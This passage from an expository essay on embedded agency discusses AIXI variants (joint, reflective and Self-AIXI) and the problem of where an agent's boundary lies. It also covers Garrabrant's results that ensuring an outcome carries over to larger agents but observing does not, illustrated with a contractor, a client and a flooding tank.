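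Wyeth and Hutter also found a fix that works in some environments. The probabilities in the original calculation can add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. If joint AIXI rescales them to add up to one, its predictions become correct in the long run for every computable environment without chance events, whatever actions the agent takes. They think this is unlikely to extend to environments with chance events, but the question is open.

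The sequence that defeats joint AIXI is uncomputable, and in the proof an adversary chooses it. Joint AIXI's own policy might never produce such a sequence, so nobody knows whether the agent would behave badly in practice. But the result helps explain why theorists assume a boundary. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's decision to treat actions separately.

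They are more hopeful about *reflective AIXI*, which MIRI researchers proposed in 2015. It allows the programs on the list to consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that themselves use the oracle. The agent is then no more powerful than the environments it considers, and a computer could in principle approximate it, more closely the longer it ran. But the theory still gives the agent unlimited computation, so it doesn't address the problem that Emmy is smaller than her world.

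Another variant, *Self-AIXI*, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It assumes that the two are independent, which is false for the robots in separate rooms, because each robot's policy is also a fact about the other's environment. Joint AIXI doesn't make this assumption, but it is still told which entries in the sequence are its own actions, so someone else has drawn the boundary between it and its environment.

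### A rule for choosing, or a proof that the choice does not matter

A rule that takes an unlabelled description of a world and returns a frame would be one kind of progress. Orseau and Ring's grid would be a good test. Someone could run the grid for a thousand steps, until the agent had drifted away from its starting square, and then use the rule to identify which cells were now the agent. If the result was correct, freezing those cells should stop the heart from avoiding gliders, while freezing a similar number of other cells usually should not. The rule should also select the walker over the weather, and it should report when it can't produce an answer, as might happen with the two robots.

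The other kind would be a proof that a conclusion holds in every frame in some range, so that nobody has to pick one. Garrabrant hopes to separate the features of agency that depend on the description from those that do not, and his framework already gives some such results. For example, in any frame whose environment has at least one option, an agent cannot both control and observe the same thing. To both control and observe whether she carries her umbrella, the walker would need an option that amounted to "carry it if and only if I am not carrying it".

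If an agent can ensure an outcome whatever its environment does, a larger agent that includes part of that environment can also ensure it. In a simple version of the tank example, the tank floods only if the valve is open while the pump is running. The contractor can ensure that there is no flood by leaving the valve shut, and the client can ensure it by leaving the pump off, so the two together can ensure it too. An investigator who concludes that the contractor could have prevented the flood does not need to withdraw that conclusion after widening the boundary to include the client.

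The converse does not hold. To finish the inspection without a flood, someone has to open the valve while the pump is off. The two parties can ensure this together, but neither can alone, so whether "the agent" could have completed the job safely depends on which agent we mean.

Ensuring carries over from an agent to a group that includes it, but observing does not. If the contractor has a gauge that shows whether the pump is running, and can act on what it shows, the contractor observes the pump. The contractor and the client together control the pump, so by Garrabrant's theorem they do not observe it, although they have the same gauge. A finding that "they could have seen that the pump was on" might therefore be true of the contractor but, in Garrabrant's sense of observing, false of the pair.
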